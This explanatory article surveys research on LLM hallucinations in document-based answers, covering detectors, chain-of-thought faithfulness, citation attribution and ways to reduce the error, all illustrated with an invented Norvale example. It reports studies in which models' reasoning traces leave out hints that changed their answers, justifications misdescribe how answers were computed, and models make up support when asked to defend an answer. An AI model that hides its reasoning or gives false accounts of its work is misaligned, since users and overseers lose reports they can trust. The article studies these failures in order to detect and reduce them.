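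If GPT-5.4 was right about every labelling error, about 1,615 of the missed spans should not have been marked. The detector's success rate would then be

$$\frac{7{,}542}{10{,}066 - 1{,}615} \approx 89\%,$$

assuming that the spans it found were all valid. The disputed labels therefore make a difference of about 14 percentage points. No person checked GPT-5.4's classifications, so the higher figure is uncertain.

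### Deleting a fact to create a known error

Researchers can avoid disputed labels by deliberately removing facts from the source. BN, Shing and colleagues (2025), in *Fact-Controlled Diagnosis of Hallucinations in Medical Text Summarization*, started with doctor-patient conversations and their clinical summaries. They used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to pick separate facts from a summary, then had a model rewrite the conversation without them. The rest of the conversation kept its meaning and still sounded natural.

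The researchers did not change the summary. If they deleted one fact from its source, they knew which statement in the summary the source no longer supported, and they could test whether a detector flagged that statement.

This method tests detectors. It doesn't show how readily a model guesses or what it would put in the gap, because no model wrote a new summary from the shortened conversation. The deleted fact is also still true of the original patient, whereas "Hull" is a guess from related information. A detector could learn to flag facts missing from the source and still accept a value that belongs to someone else.

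Deleting a fact from the source can also leave clues to it. If a conversation no longer mentions diabetes but still mentions that the patient takes a diabetes drug, a reader may infer the diagnosis. Whether a summary that states the diagnosis is unsupported depends on how much inference the standard allows.

BN and colleagues also built a set of naturally occurring hallucinations from the same source of conversations. *MedHal* (2025), a dataset for training and testing medical detectors, used that set as one of its tests. It counts information absent from the source together with information the summary misinterprets, so a score on it would combine this error with misreading.

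Researchers could use the deletion method to measure the error itself by removing a new plant's location from a document, asking a model where the plant is, and checking whether it gives the location of a related entity.

### The cost of false alarms

When most answers are supported, even a good detector can produce more false alarms than correct warnings. Chegini and colleagues tested how detectors perform when users can tolerate very few false alarms. One of the detectors was Lynx-8B, a model trained to judge whether an answer agrees with a supplied text. They ran it with and without reasoning.

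Reasoning raised the detector's average accuracy from 71.9% to 83.0%. At the normal threshold with reasoning, it found 82.9% of the hallucinations but also flagged 17.3% of the supported answers. When the researchers made the threshold strict enough to flag at most 1% of supported answers, the detector found 35.4% of the hallucinations with reasoning and 46.5% without it.

Suppose an analyst has 1,000 answers, of which 30 are unsupported. (The 30 is invented.) With Lynx-8B's average rates, the expected results are:

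| Setting | Errors found | False alarms | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| With reasoning, normal threshold | 25 | 168 | 13% |
| With reasoning, strict threshold | 11 | 10 | 52% |
| Without reasoning, strict threshold | 14 | 10 | 59% |

An analyst who has time to reread 193 answers should use the normal threshold, because it misses only five errors. A program that automatically rejects every flagged answer may need the strict threshold, although that one misses more than half of the errors.

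Chegini and colleagues attribute the drop to the detectors' confidence. As a detector reasons, its score tends to move towards one extreme, even when its verdict is wrong. A strict threshold cannot easily remove false alarms with such extreme scores. The gap closed when the threshold was loosened to allow a 5% false-alarm rate, where Lynx-8B found 60.5% of the hallucinations with reasoning and 59.0% without.

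These results are compatible with Huang and Lane's finding that reasoning usually helps, because they scored models without limiting false alarms. The best choice also varies by dataset. On questions about COVID-19, with false alarms held to 1%, a larger reasoning model, QwQ-32B, found 70.6% of hallucinations with reasoning and 26.6% without. Averaging its two scores for each answer raised the share found to 79.2%.

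### When every sample agrees

Some methods look for disagreement instead of comparing an answer with the document. SelfCheckGPT, for example, asks a model the same question several times and treats inconsistent answers as a warning. A related method groups the answers by meaning and calculates their entropy,

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i,$$

where $p_i$ is the share of answers in group $i$. Higher entropy means more disagreement.

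Suppose ten attempts at the Norvale question give "Leeds" four times, "Hull" three times and "Newcastle" three times. The entropy is about 1.09, close to the maximum of 1.10 for three groups, so the method would give a warning. If all ten attempts give "Hull", the entropy is 0, and the wrong answer looks as reliable as a fact copied from the document.

Agreement is a real possibility for this error because every attempt starts from the same document, with the same clue about the contractor. If a model answers "Hull" with a probability of 0.95 each time, and the attempts are independent, the chance that all ten agree is

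$$0.95^{10} \approx 0.60.$$

More attempts would occasionally produce a different answer, but "Hull" would still be the most common. Pure invention should be easier to catch. In the test described earlier, DeepSeek-V3 gave three different wrong birthdays for Adam Kalai, and the disagreement alone was enough to show that something was wrong. Huang and Lane did not test sampling methods, so their benchmark does not measure how much easier it is in practice.

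Even when answers vary, a program has to decide which differences matter. "Leeds" and "Yorkshire" are compatible, since a plant in Leeds would be in Yorkshire, but a program that counted them as agreement would miss a sign that the model was guessing.

Checking the answer with a second model helps only if that model does not make the same assumption, and two models may both have learned that companies expand near home. Repeated sampling is most useful when some attempts abstain. If seven answers are "Hull" and three are that the document gives no location, a reader should not simply accept the majority answer, because checking the document carefully can show that the other three are right.

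## What does the model's own justification show?

A user who doubts the answer "Hull" can ask the model to justify it, but the justification may sound reasonable whether or not the document supports the answer.

### Four kinds of reply

Models tend to answer this question in one of four ways. The replies below are invented.

In the most useful reply, the model explains its inference: "The document doesn't name a site. Harrow Civil is building the plant and has its base in Hull, and contractors usually work near home, so I took Hull as the likeliest place." The user can then see the missing premise, that contractors usually work near home, and easily reject it.

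The model may instead withdraw the answer: "I apologize, that was a mistake. The document doesn't give the third plant's location." The user can confirm that the location is missing by reading the document, but still doesn't know how the model arrived at "Hull."

Third, the model may cite a passage that does not support its answer. For example, it may write, "The last sentence gives the location: 'Harrow Civil, a contractor based in Hull, will build it.'" The quotation is accurate, but it gives only the contractor's location.

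Finally, the model may invent a quotation: "The document states that 'the third plant will occupy a site on the eastern edge of Hull.'" A user can catch this immediately with a text search. A small change to a real sentence, such as "Harrow Civil will build it in Hull", is more dangerous because a user who roughly remembers the document may not search for it.

### An argument and a report

A user can read a model's justification as an argument for the answer or as a report of how the model produced it. The user can check the argument's reasons against the document with the manual check from the previous section, regardless of how the model arrived at the answer. Checking the report requires other evidence, because the document cannot confirm or refute it.

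The same justification can succeed in one role and fail in the other:

| Answer and its real origin | Justification | As an argument | As a report |
|---|---|---|---|
| "2028", which the model read in the document | "The document gives 2028 as the opening year" | Holds | True |
| "2028", which the model guessed from how long such plants usually take | "The document gives 2028 as the opening year" | Holds | False |
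| "Hull", which the model inferred from the contractor's base | "Contractors usually work near home" | Fails | True |
| "Hull", which came from a binding error | "Contractors usually work near home" | Fails | False |

Someone who wants to know only whether the document supports the answer needs only the argument. The report matters to a developer who wants to prevent the error, because a binding error and a bad assumption may need different fixes. It also matters to a user who wants to predict the model's next mistake.

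Sarkar and colleagues cite the design principle that tools for checking machine-written text should not have a language model audit itself. Users follow this principle when they check the argument against the document themselves instead of trusting the model's report.

A report is faithful if it describes what actually produced the answer. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, give a fuller definition for reasoning traces, which researchers often call chains of thought. They list four requirements:

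- **Causal relevance:** changing a step should be able to change the answer. If the model still answers "Hull" after someone reverses the step "contractors work near home", that step was irrelevant.
- **Causal dependence:** the answer must depend on the stated reasoning and not on some other, hidden factor.
- **Completeness:** the explanation must include every important cause, though not every internal calculation.
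- **Soundness:** the reasoning must follow proper standards, such as logic.

Barez and colleagues list soundness as one of four jointly necessary requirements, but they also write that it isn't strictly required, because a model can reason badly. It is better to leave soundness out for the Norvale question, because a faithful explanation can describe a bad inference.

### Hints that the trace leaves out

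Most of the evidence concerns reasoning traces, not justifications. The difference matters because a model writes its trace before the answer, so the trace can influence the answer. A justification comes after the answer and at best describes a computation that has already finished.

The standard test is to add something to the prompt that changes the answer and check whether the trace mentions it. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues arranged multiple-choice questions so that the correct option always appeared in the same position, such as B. According to Barez and colleagues, GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often picked the option in that position on a new question even when it was wrong. Accuracy fell by as much as 36%. The traces never mentioned the pattern and argued in detail for the wrong answers.

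Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) applied a similar test to newer models by adding hints such as "the answer is C". The measure was

$$\text{acknowledgment rate} = \frac{\text{traces that admit the hint's influence}}{\text{answers that the hint changed}}.$$

Barez and colleagues report that the rate at which traces mentioned the hint was about 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. The traces that left out the hint were longer on average than those that mentioned it.

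Results from these two models did not generalize well to others. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) gave 12 open reasoning models 498 multiple-choice questions with six kinds of hint. Across the 10,276 answers that a hint changed, the rate at which models acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Training method and model family predicted this rate better than model size did. The rate also varied with the kind of hint, and was only 53.9% when the hint was an answer suggested by the user.

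Young also searched for words that acknowledge the hint and found them in about 87.5% of the traces but only 28.6% of the final answers. Young suggests that models systematically suppress the acknowledgment. A simpler explanation is that final answers are short and leave out most of what the trace contains. Either way, a user who sees only the answer misses most of the acknowledgments. The exact rates are uncertain because three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave results up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

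In the Norvale case, a model would probably mention the contractor's base, which is the obvious cue. It is less likely to mention subtler influences, such as the fact that the question asked for a city.

### Opposite questions, same answer

Because hints are artificial, *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2025) looked for the same problem in ordinary questions. The paper used 4,834 pairs of yes-or-no questions, asking, for example, whether one river or film came before another in some ranking. The second question in each pair reversed the first, and the correct answer to exactly one of them was "yes".

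One pair of questions compared the Ajay River in India with Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. When asked whether the river was south of the salt flat, Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly answered no. Its stated reason was that India is in the Northern Hemisphere and Argentina in the Southern. When asked whether the salt flat was south of the river, it wrongly answered no. This time its stated reason was that "south of" has no useful meaning for places on different continents. It answered no to the first question in 198 of 200 attempts and to the second in 126 of 200.

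Each argument looks plausible alone, but together they suggest that the model was biased towards answering "no" and produced arguments to fit that answer. In other pairs, models changed the facts, such as by giving the same film two different release dates.

Arcuschin and colleagues counted a pair only if accuracy on its two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points and the errors matched a general lean towards "yes" or "no" on similar questions. By this strict standard, the rate was 13.49% for GPT-4o-mini but much lower for the best models of early 2025, such as DeepSeek-R1 (0.37%) and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a short reasoning budget (0.04%).

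The researchers acknowledge another possible explanation, that rewording a question changes which facts the model recalls. As evidence against this, they found that the models' internal vectors partly encoded the lean towards "yes" or "no" before the reasoning began.

An evaluator could adapt the test to the Norvale document by asking whether the third plant will be nearer to Hull than to Leeds, and then whether it will be nearer to Leeds than to Hull. The model should abstain both times. If it answers "yes" to both and cites the contractor the first time and the sister plant the second, neither reason explains its answers.

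### A familiar method that the model did not use

The clearest example of a false justification comes from simple arithmetic. Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One internal path estimated the rough size of the sum while another worked out its last digit, and the two combined to give 95. When the researchers asked the model how it found the answer, it described the school method of adding the digits in columns and carrying the 1.

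Anthropic's explanation is that the model found its own way to add during training but learned to explain addition from human-written text.

The same could happen with "Hull". A person would probably explain that answer by saying "Contractors usually work near home". A model could give the same reason because it resembles human explanations, even if "Hull" came from a binding error. The arithmetic example is a single case from a 2024 model. It shows that such a mismatch can happen, but not how often justifications are wrong, or that a model can never describe its own processing correctly.

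Two other examples from the same research show that a trace can be accurate for one problem and false for the next. When Claude had to find the square root of 0.64 as part of a problem, its trace matched its internal activity, which included finding the square root of 64. For a problem that required the cosine of a large number, the trace described a calculation, but the researchers found no sign that Claude had done one. If the prompt also contained a hint, Claude sometimes worked backwards from it. In the case Barez and colleagues describe, the hint gave the final answer as 4, and Claude produced 0.8 as the cosine because that would lead to 4.

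### When the trace does matter

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) argues that hint tests exaggerate the problem, because a trace that leaves out a hint may be incomplete without being false. In the paper's own hint tests on three small models, at least 80% of the traces left out the hint that had changed the answer. Zaman and Srivastava then examined those traces in other ways.

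First, they replaced each trace with three dots. If the answer changed, the trace must have contributed to the original answer. The answer changed for more than 20% of the traces in many of their tests, and for up to 60% in one.

They also generated many traces for each question and estimated the chance that at least one of $k$ traces would mention the hint. When the hint was that a Stanford professor favoured an answer, one model's chance approached 0.9 at $k = 16$. They take this as evidence that the model can report the hint but often leaves it out to save space.

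That figure is less reassuring for a user who sees one trace. If each trace mentions the hint with probability $p$, and $p$ is the same for every question, then

$$1 - (1-p)^{16} = 0.9 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx 0.13.$$

A single trace would still leave out the hint 87% of the time. Extra attempts also made little difference when the hint was hidden in the prompt's formatting. Zaman and Srivastava's strongest evidence is a separate analysis, which found that traces could carry part of a hint's effect to the answer without mentioning the hint. Such a trace still shows part of how the hint affected the answer.

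How much a trace matters also seems to depend on the difficulty of the task. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) tests whether a trace matters by cutting it short and asking the model for its answer. If the model gives the same answer with only half the trace, the remaining reasoning probably did not produce it.

Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, changed one step of a correct trace to make it wrong, deleted everything after it and had the model continue. The model could ignore the false step, correct it or end up with a wrong answer. These are the results for Gemma-2-9B:

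| Test | Normal accuracy | Wrong answer after the false step |
|---|---|---|
| School math problems | 86.5% | 3.9% |
| General knowledge | 74.8% | 22.3% |
| Hard reasoning | 57.9% | 40.9% |

The model usually reached the right answer on the easy problems whatever the trace contained, but false steps had much more influence on the harder ones. Difficulty explains most of this gap, though part of it could come from the kind of change, since Jia and Mu altered numbers in the math problems and words in the other two tests. When they altered words in the math problems instead, the model made errors only 6.5% of the time, compared with 64.5% when they altered numbers in hard arithmetic.

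The same pattern appeared in a Llama model but was weaker in a small DeepSeek model with reasoning training, which resisted false steps better. The experiment shows that the written steps influence the answer, but this is only part of being faithful, because a model can follow its steps closely and still leave out why it wrote a particular one.

For the Norvale question, this suggests that a trace may reveal less about "Hull" than about "Yorkshire". The model can copy "Hull" from the text without written reasoning. The longer route to "Yorkshire" requires connecting several cities to a county and the county to the plant, so the written steps are more likely to matter.

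### Where unsupported claims enter the trace

A trace can also show where a model goes beyond its source. In *Tracing Hallucinations in LLM Reasoning for UML Class Diagram Generation*, Rahmanian, Khomh and colleagues (2026) asked DeepSeek-R1 to turn written requirements into class diagrams, which show the kinds of object a program will handle and how they relate. They compared the requirements, the trace and the diagram for 60 runs.

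One set of requirements for a movie shop stated that the shop orders a movie when it is not available. The model's trace gave reordering from a supplier as a possible meaning, and the model added a "Supplier" and a "RestockOrder" to its plan. The requirements mention neither. This closely resembles a derived value, because the model inferred the supplier from related information. Such additions are easy to miss because they are sensible guesses.

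Mismatches between the requirements and the trace made up 30.9% of the errors in these runs, and mismatches between the trace and the diagram made up 48.2%. In 20 runs of the newer DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the shares were 56.7% and 5.8%. The newer model's diagrams therefore followed its traces more closely, and most of its errors arose before it wrote the diagram. These figures are shares of all errors, not error rates, and 20 runs is a small sample.

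Rahmanian and colleagues also noticed what they call prompt echoing, in which the model repeated part of the requirements, often after a phrase such as "the problem says", and then drew a conclusion that the words did not support. In one case, it repeated that a project's work products are "created, used, updated, and elaborated" during the project. It then concluded that they were parts of the project that could not exist without it, which the text did not imply. The Norvale equivalent would be a trace in which the model quotes the sentence about Harrow Civil and concludes that the plant must be in Hull.

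A program could easily find places where a trace quotes the source just before a decision. Rahmanian and colleagues suggest flagging these for review, but they did not count how often such quotations lead to errors, and many would come before good conclusions.

Unsupported claims in a trace do not always reach the answer. Nie, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps*, tested small reasoning models on questions about news articles and had a larger model judge every sentence of their traces:

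| Model | Supported answers | Traces with no unsupported sentence | Traces with no unsupported key step |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 67.4% | 6.0% | 39.1% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 92.0% | 28.4% | 52.9% |

The 6% pass rate makes the traces look worse than they are, because a single unsupported sentence fails a trace even if it is irrelevant to the answer. If a trace had 30 sentences (an invented number) and each independently had a 91% chance of being supported, only about 6% of traces would pass, since $0.91^{30} \approx 0.06$. The last column is more informative because it covers only the steps most relevant to the answer. Even on those steps, the smaller model's traces passed much less often than its answers.

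Nie and colleagues then had GPT-5.2 write new questions about the unsupported claims in traces that had ended in correct answers. The smaller model gave unsupported answers to 59.5% of these questions, and Qwen3-1.7B to 48.8%. The researchers kept only the most damaging of five questions for each trace, so ordinary follow-up questions would cause fewer errors. Still, the result shows that an unsupported claim can cause errors on later questions even when the original answer was correct.

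These articles contained the answers, so the study does not show what the models would write in a trace when a fact is missing. Both models are also tiny by current standards.

### Citations added after the answer

A citation is a short justification, and it too can be read as an argument or as a report. In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) call a citation correct if the cited document supports the statement, and faithful only if the document also helped cause the statement.

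Their example is the question "What is the capital of Germany?" A model could remember the answer, "Berlin", and then look for a document to cite. If the document names Berlin as the capital, the citation is correct but not faithful. The citation is also incorrect if the document only praises Berlin's nightlife, because the model has matched the word "Berlin" and not the claim. A model makes the same mistake when it cites the sentence about Harrow Civil for "Hull".

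In their experiment, models chose up to 57% of the citations to fit an answer they already had. Some systems are designed to write the answer first and search for sources afterwards. Such a citation still works for a reader who only wants to verify that Berlin is the capital, because the cited document supports the claim. But it falsely suggests that the model relies on its documents, and the same model may also answer from memory when the documents disagree with that memory or lack the fact.

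Newer models also give right answers with the wrong evidence. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CiteVQA*, asked 20 models 1,897 questions about PDF documents that averaged about 41 pages. Each model had to answer and mark the part of the page that supported its answer. A strict score counted a response only if both were right:

| Model | Average grade for the answer (out of 100) | Answer and evidence both right |
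|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 86.1 | 76.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 84.5 | 65.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 87.1 | 59.0% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 85.9 | 17.5% |

The first column is an average grade and the second is a share of questions, so the difference between them is not the share of right answers with wrong evidence. The columns still show that these four models answered about equally well but differed greatly in how well they cited, so a good answer is weak evidence that the citation beside it is sound.

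Carelessly drawn boxes accounted for only 1% to 5% of the failures, while citations of the wrong page or the wrong part of a page accounted for 35% to 52%. But a wrong citation does not prove that the answer came from somewhere else, because a model may read the right table and then fail to cite it.

### Defending and withdrawing an answer

A user unsatisfied with the first justification may ask, "Are you sure?" The model might then defend "Hull" with a new false claim, such as "Yes, Norvale announced the Hull site in April." The added detail makes the answer more convincing, but the document contains no such announcement.

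Arcuschin and colleagues saw something similar when they gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet a larger reasoning budget. With 1,024 tokens, the model declined to answer some questions because it lacked information. With 64,000 tokens, it wrote a longer trace and made up reasons to answer them yes or no. No user was challenging the model, so the example shows only that more reasoning can produce more false support for an answer.

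A model may defend a wrong answer because its earlier text becomes part of its prompt. Once it has written "The third plant will be in Hull", a sentence that agrees may be more likely to come next than one that contradicts it. Anthropic found a related effect in Claude 3.5 Haiku. After a trick led the model to begin a dangerous reply, units that favour grammar and consistency pushed it to finish the sentence, and it refused only in the next one. Anthropic did not test in that research whether the same effect makes a model defend a wrong answer about a document.

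Conversely, a model may give up a correct answer. Young describes earlier research in which five leading assistants consistently shifted towards answers that users suggested. Jia and Mu note that a model asked to review its own work does not reliably correct it without outside information. A model that withdraws an answer may therefore be responding to the user's doubt rather than to the document.

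Suppose a model has given 1,000 answers, of which 30 are unsupported. When a user challenges every answer, the model withdraws 80% of the unsupported ones and 20% of the supported ones. (These rates are invented.) It withdraws 24 unsupported answers and 194 supported ones, so the share of withdrawals that are justified is

$$\frac{24}{24 + 194} \approx 11\%.$$

A user can test for this by also challenging an answer that the document clearly supports, such as "2028". If the model withdraws that answer as readily as "Hull", its withdrawals are not evidence that an answer is unsupported. If it defends "2028" by citing the right sentence and withdraws "Hull", the withdrawal is some evidence that "Hull" is unsupported, although checking the document is more reliable.

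### Editing the document to test the reason

The best way to test a stated reason without looking inside the model is to change the document and ask again. Suppose the model justifies "Hull" by saying that contractors work near home. The test runs as follows:

1. Write down what the reason predicts. Here, the answer should follow the contractor and should not depend on the sister plants.
2. Move the contractor by changing "Hull" to "Plymouth", a city far from Leeds and Bradford.
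3. In a separate copy of the original, delete the sister plants' locations, so that the first sentence reads "Norvale Cells makes battery packs."
4. Make one more copy with an irrelevant change, such as a different opening year, to see how much the answers vary anyway.
5. Ask the original question about every version several times, each time in a fresh session. Otherwise, the model could repeat its earlier answer from the conversation.
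6. Compare the changes in the answers with the prediction.

Here are invented results for 20 attempts at each version. The model gave almost the same answers for the copy with a different opening year as for the original, so the table leaves that copy out.

| Document | Hull | Plymouth | Leeds or Bradford | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 14 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Contractor in Plymouth | 0 | 5 | 8 | 7 |
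| No locations for the sister plants | 7 | 0 | 0 | 13 |

If the contractor's base were the only reason, "Plymouth" should have appeared about 14 times in the second row and "Hull" about 14 times in the third. The contractor clearly had some influence, since "Plymouth" appeared five times. But the justification was incomplete because it did not mention that Hull is near the other plants, which seems to be partly why the model favoured it.

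If the answer changed to "Plymouth" every time, that would show that the contractor's city determined it, but not that the model used a premise about where contractors work. A binding error would also produce "Plymouth". Replacing the contractor with an auditor, as suggested earlier, would help to distinguish these two explanations.

### ContextCite

*ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) automates a version of this test. It deletes random sets of sentences from the document, measures how the probability of the original answer changes, and then scores each sentence's influence.

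For a document of $d$ sentences, let $v_i$ be 1 if sentence $i$ is kept and 0 if it is deleted, and let $p(v)$ be the probability that the model assigns to its original answer. ContextCite fits the formula

$$\ln\frac{p(v)}{1-p(v)} \approx b + w_1v_1 + w_2v_2 + \dots + w_dv_d,$$

where $w_i$ is the score of sentence $i$. The fitting procedure sets most scores to zero, because a few sentences usually account for most of an answer. In one example, 32 sets of deletions were enough for a text of 98 sentences.

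The Norvale document has three sentences. Suppose the fit for "Hull" gives these invented values: $b = -4.6$, $w_1 = 0.5$ for the sister plants, $w_2 = 0.5$ for the approval of the third plant, and $w_3 = 4$ for the contractor. With all three sentences, the right side is 0.4, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.60. Removing the first sentence lowers the probability to 0.48, while removing the third lowers it to 0.03, so the sentence about the contractor is by far the most important.

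A sentence with a high score helped cause the answer, but it may not support the answer. Cohen-Wang and colleagues propose that an answer is less likely to be accurate if the sentences that caused it do not also support it. They found that showing a model the sentences that caused its statements greatly improved its ability to verify them. The third sentence causes the answer "Hull" without supporting it, so by their proposal "Hull" is less likely to be accurate.

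The method deletes sentences but does not change them, so it cannot show whether the answer would change to the Plymouth area if the contractor were based there. It can also underestimate the influence of clues that duplicate each other. If the sister plants and the contractor are each enough to suggest "Yorkshire", deleting one of them may have little effect. The method also requires the probability of the original answer, which a user of a commercial chatbot may not be able to get.

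Repeating the deletions for every answer also takes time. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) describes a method that learns from many examples how a model's attention relates to the effect of deletions. This training takes a lot of computation, but scoring a new answer afterwards takes little.

### Reading the model's activity as text

Researchers are also trying to translate a model's internal activity into words, rather than rely on its justification. In *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) do this for each token of a reasoning trace to show how ideas emerge and pass from layer to layer. They then train a classifier on the results to detect where a trace stops being faithful. For "Hull", such a tool might show whether anything about contractors working near home was active before the model chose the city.

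The translation can be wrong too, so it needs testing just as a justification does. Anthropic acknowledges related limits in its method of tracing a model's internal steps. The method captures only a fraction of the computation, even for short prompts, and some of what it shows may come from the tools rather than the model.

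## What reduces the error, and at what cost?

A user can reduce the error by changing the request, the output format or the checks on the output. A developer can also change the training. Most studies of these methods count unsupported answers in general, not specifically values that come from related entities.

### Permission to abstain

The easiest measure is to instruct the model to reply "not given" if the document does not state the answer. Hintsanen tested this on 50 questions. For ten of them, the text was related to the question but did not contain the answer. On those ten, GPT-4o-mini gave three wrong answers without the instruction and none with it. Over all 50 questions, the hallucination rate fell from 38% to 0% for GPT-4o-mini, from 30% to 0% for GPT-4o and from 50% to 6% for GPT-3.5-turbo.

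The drawback was that GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o each abstained on one of the ten questions that the text did answer. The instruction also worked less well on GPT-3.5-turbo, the weakest model, which abstained on only 62 of another 100 questions that came with no text. GPT-4o abstained on all 100.

### A form with room for "not given"

An instruction may fail if the output format gives the model no way to abstain. *PhantomFill* (Usman, 2026) asked 13 models how people had reacted to social media posts that showed the number of replies but not their text. GPT-5.5 made up a reaction in every trial when a form required a value, in 2% of trials when it answered in prose, and in none when every field of the form accepted "insufficient evidence" or an empty value.

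A second test is closer to the Norvale question. Support tickets gave a priority level and the number of earlier contacts, but no transcript of the customer's call. GPT-5.5 had to choose the customer's mood from a fixed list, and it did so in all 20 trials. For a high-priority ticket with three earlier contacts, it chose "frustrated". This resembles a derived value that relies on a premise missing from the ticket, that people who keep calling are frustrated. In a free-text field for a customer quotation, the same model wrote that none was available.

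A required field with a fixed list should therefore include "not given". But weaker models may ignore that option. All nine open models in the test still made up reactions in 60% to 100% of trials when they could decline, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in 90%. When the form required a value, an instruction not to infer people's feelings made no difference for four of six models. Others refused by breaking the format. In all 40 trials, Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote an explanation instead of filling in the form. That response is honest, but software that expects a form would handle it as a crash.

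Minimum counts cause a similar problem in lists. In *Padding to k*, Barali and Paudel (2026) gave eight open models documents that contained fewer items than the form's minimum. Stating the minimum raised the share of overlong lists from 34.5% to 55.4%. When one model had to list at least three requests from an email that contained only one, it added a background sentence and the sign-off, "Thanks, Alan". About half of the added entries would pass a check for whether they appear in the document.

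Telling the models that they could list fewer items removed this effect on average, but they then missed more of the true items. Automatic retries made the padding worse, raising the share of padded lists from 10% to 69% when Qwen3.5-9B was prompted to fix a list that was too short.

### Asking whether before asking what

A user can make a request neutral by first asking, "Does the document give a location for the third plant?" and asking for the location only if the answer is yes. This wording doesn't presuppose that the document gives a location. We have no measurement of how much this change alone reduces the error.

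The opposite approach appears to do harm. *GRACE* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested SuRe, a prompting method that assumes the supplied documents contain an answer. A DeepSeek model recognized 76% of the unanswerable questions in one dataset with ordinary prompting, but only 1% with SuRe.

Developers can also train a model to judge whether a question is answerable before trying to answer it. *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (2026) describes one such method, Judge-Then-Solve, in which the model first writes down its verdict. If it judges the question unanswerable, it must stop reasoning and abstain.

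### An evidence span before the value

A prompt can also require the model to quote supporting text from the document before it gives a value. A program can then check that the quote appears in the document and delete the value if it does not.

*Language Models Meet Vibration Testing for LEO Constellation Satellites* (2026) applied this rule to satellite test records. The program also checked that each value's number and units matched its quotation. These checks turned the remaining plausible errors into missing values, which later software can detect, but they also removed some correct values. One wrong value passed the general check because the quoted sentence did state it. Qwen-plus had extracted 65 g, the threshold for aborting a test, instead of the value that belonged in the field. Only a rule written specifically for abort thresholds caught the mistake.

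A real quotation about the wrong entity, like the sentence about Harrow Civil, may be worse than no quotation at all, because a reader who sees that the words are genuine may stop checking.

Rewording the request can reduce the error. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026) had 14 models support clinical claims with quotations. Asking for a passage that supports every point in the claim, rather than for a short passage, raised the share of claims with full support by 11.3 percentage points on average. For the Norvale question, the more demanding wording would require a passage that places the third plant in Hull, and the document has none.

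### A record that separates guesses from facts

A form should distinguish a fact that the document omits from one that the model overlooked. *ExtractBench* (2026), a test of data extraction, separates a field that the model explicitly leaves empty from one that is missing from its output. Adding a status of "stated", "inferred" or "not given" also separates facts from guesses. For two questions about the third plant, the record would be:

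```
Opening year
  value:            2028
  status:           stated
  evidence span:    "a third plant, to open in 2028"

Location
  value:            not given
  status:           not given
  evidence span:    none

Location: possible inference (optional)
  value:            Yorkshire
  status:           inferred
  based on:         existing plants in Leeds and Bradford;
                    contractor based in Hull
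  outside fact:     all three cities are in Yorkshire
  missing premise:  a company puts a new plant in the same
                    region as its other plants and its contractor
```

"Yorkshire" has its own entry because software often copies a value without its status. If the location entry read "Yorkshire, inferred", software that dropped the status would present the guess as a fact. With separate entries, it would copy "not given" as the location.

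This exact record is untested, and the extra entry for inferences could lead the model to guess. *HUGO-CS* (2026), which extracted data from research on a metal-coating process, found that a model often filled certain fields with summaries of information already recorded elsewhere, while people more often left those fields empty. The entry for inferences should therefore be optional and have no minimum count.

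### Follow-up questions that express doubt

The best-measured check comes from Polak and Morgan (2023), in *Extracting Accurate Materials Data from Research Papers with Conversational Language Models*. Their method, ChatExtract, collects a material, a value and a unit from scientific papers:

1. The model decides whether a sentence contains the property at all.
2. If it does, the program adds the paper's title and the preceding sentence, and the model decides whether the passage gives one value or several.
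3. For one value, the model answers separate questions about the value, unit and material, and it may reply that any of them is missing.
4. For several values, the model makes a table. The program then asks about each entry, suggests that it may be wrong, and requires a yes or no.
5. A negative answer removes the data from the results.

The questions stay in one conversation, and the program repeats the passage each time.

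The main test used bulk modulus, a measure of how strongly a material resists compression. Papers often report it beside other properties with similar names and the same units, which makes a wrong value easy to pick up. The test set had 100 sentences with the data and 1,912 sentences that contained numbers but not the data. These are the results for GPT-4, with precision and recall counted over extracted values:

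| Version | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| With follow-up questions | 90.8% | 87.7% |
| Without them | 42.7% | 98.9% |

The version without follow-up questions still let the model reply that data was missing, so permission alone was not enough to prevent the errors. Most of the extra errors came from passages that did not contain the property. The test therefore closely matches the first half of the Norvale error, which is giving a value when the text has none. Polak and Morgan did not count how many of the wrong values belonged to a related material or property.

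Starting a new conversation for each question lowered GPT-3.5's recall from 65.4% to 54.7% and left its precision almost unchanged. On a harder property, where the data had many ranges and vaguely named materials, the full method reached only 76.9% precision and 63.1% recall before any cleaning.

*Extracting OPQRST in Electronic Health Records using Large Language Models with Reasoning* (2025) reports that having the model verify its own answer raised the F1 score from 0.86 to 0.94. This result covers only one field, the onset of a patient's symptoms, and does not separate missing facts from misread ones.

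### A second model that sees only the evidence

A second model can check an answer without reading the whole document. To check the answer "Hull", it would be given the claim "Norvale's third plant will be in Hull" and the sentence about Harrow Civil. It would not be given the text about the plants in Leeds and Bradford, which makes a site in the region seem more likely. No result here separately measures the benefit of hiding the rest of the text.

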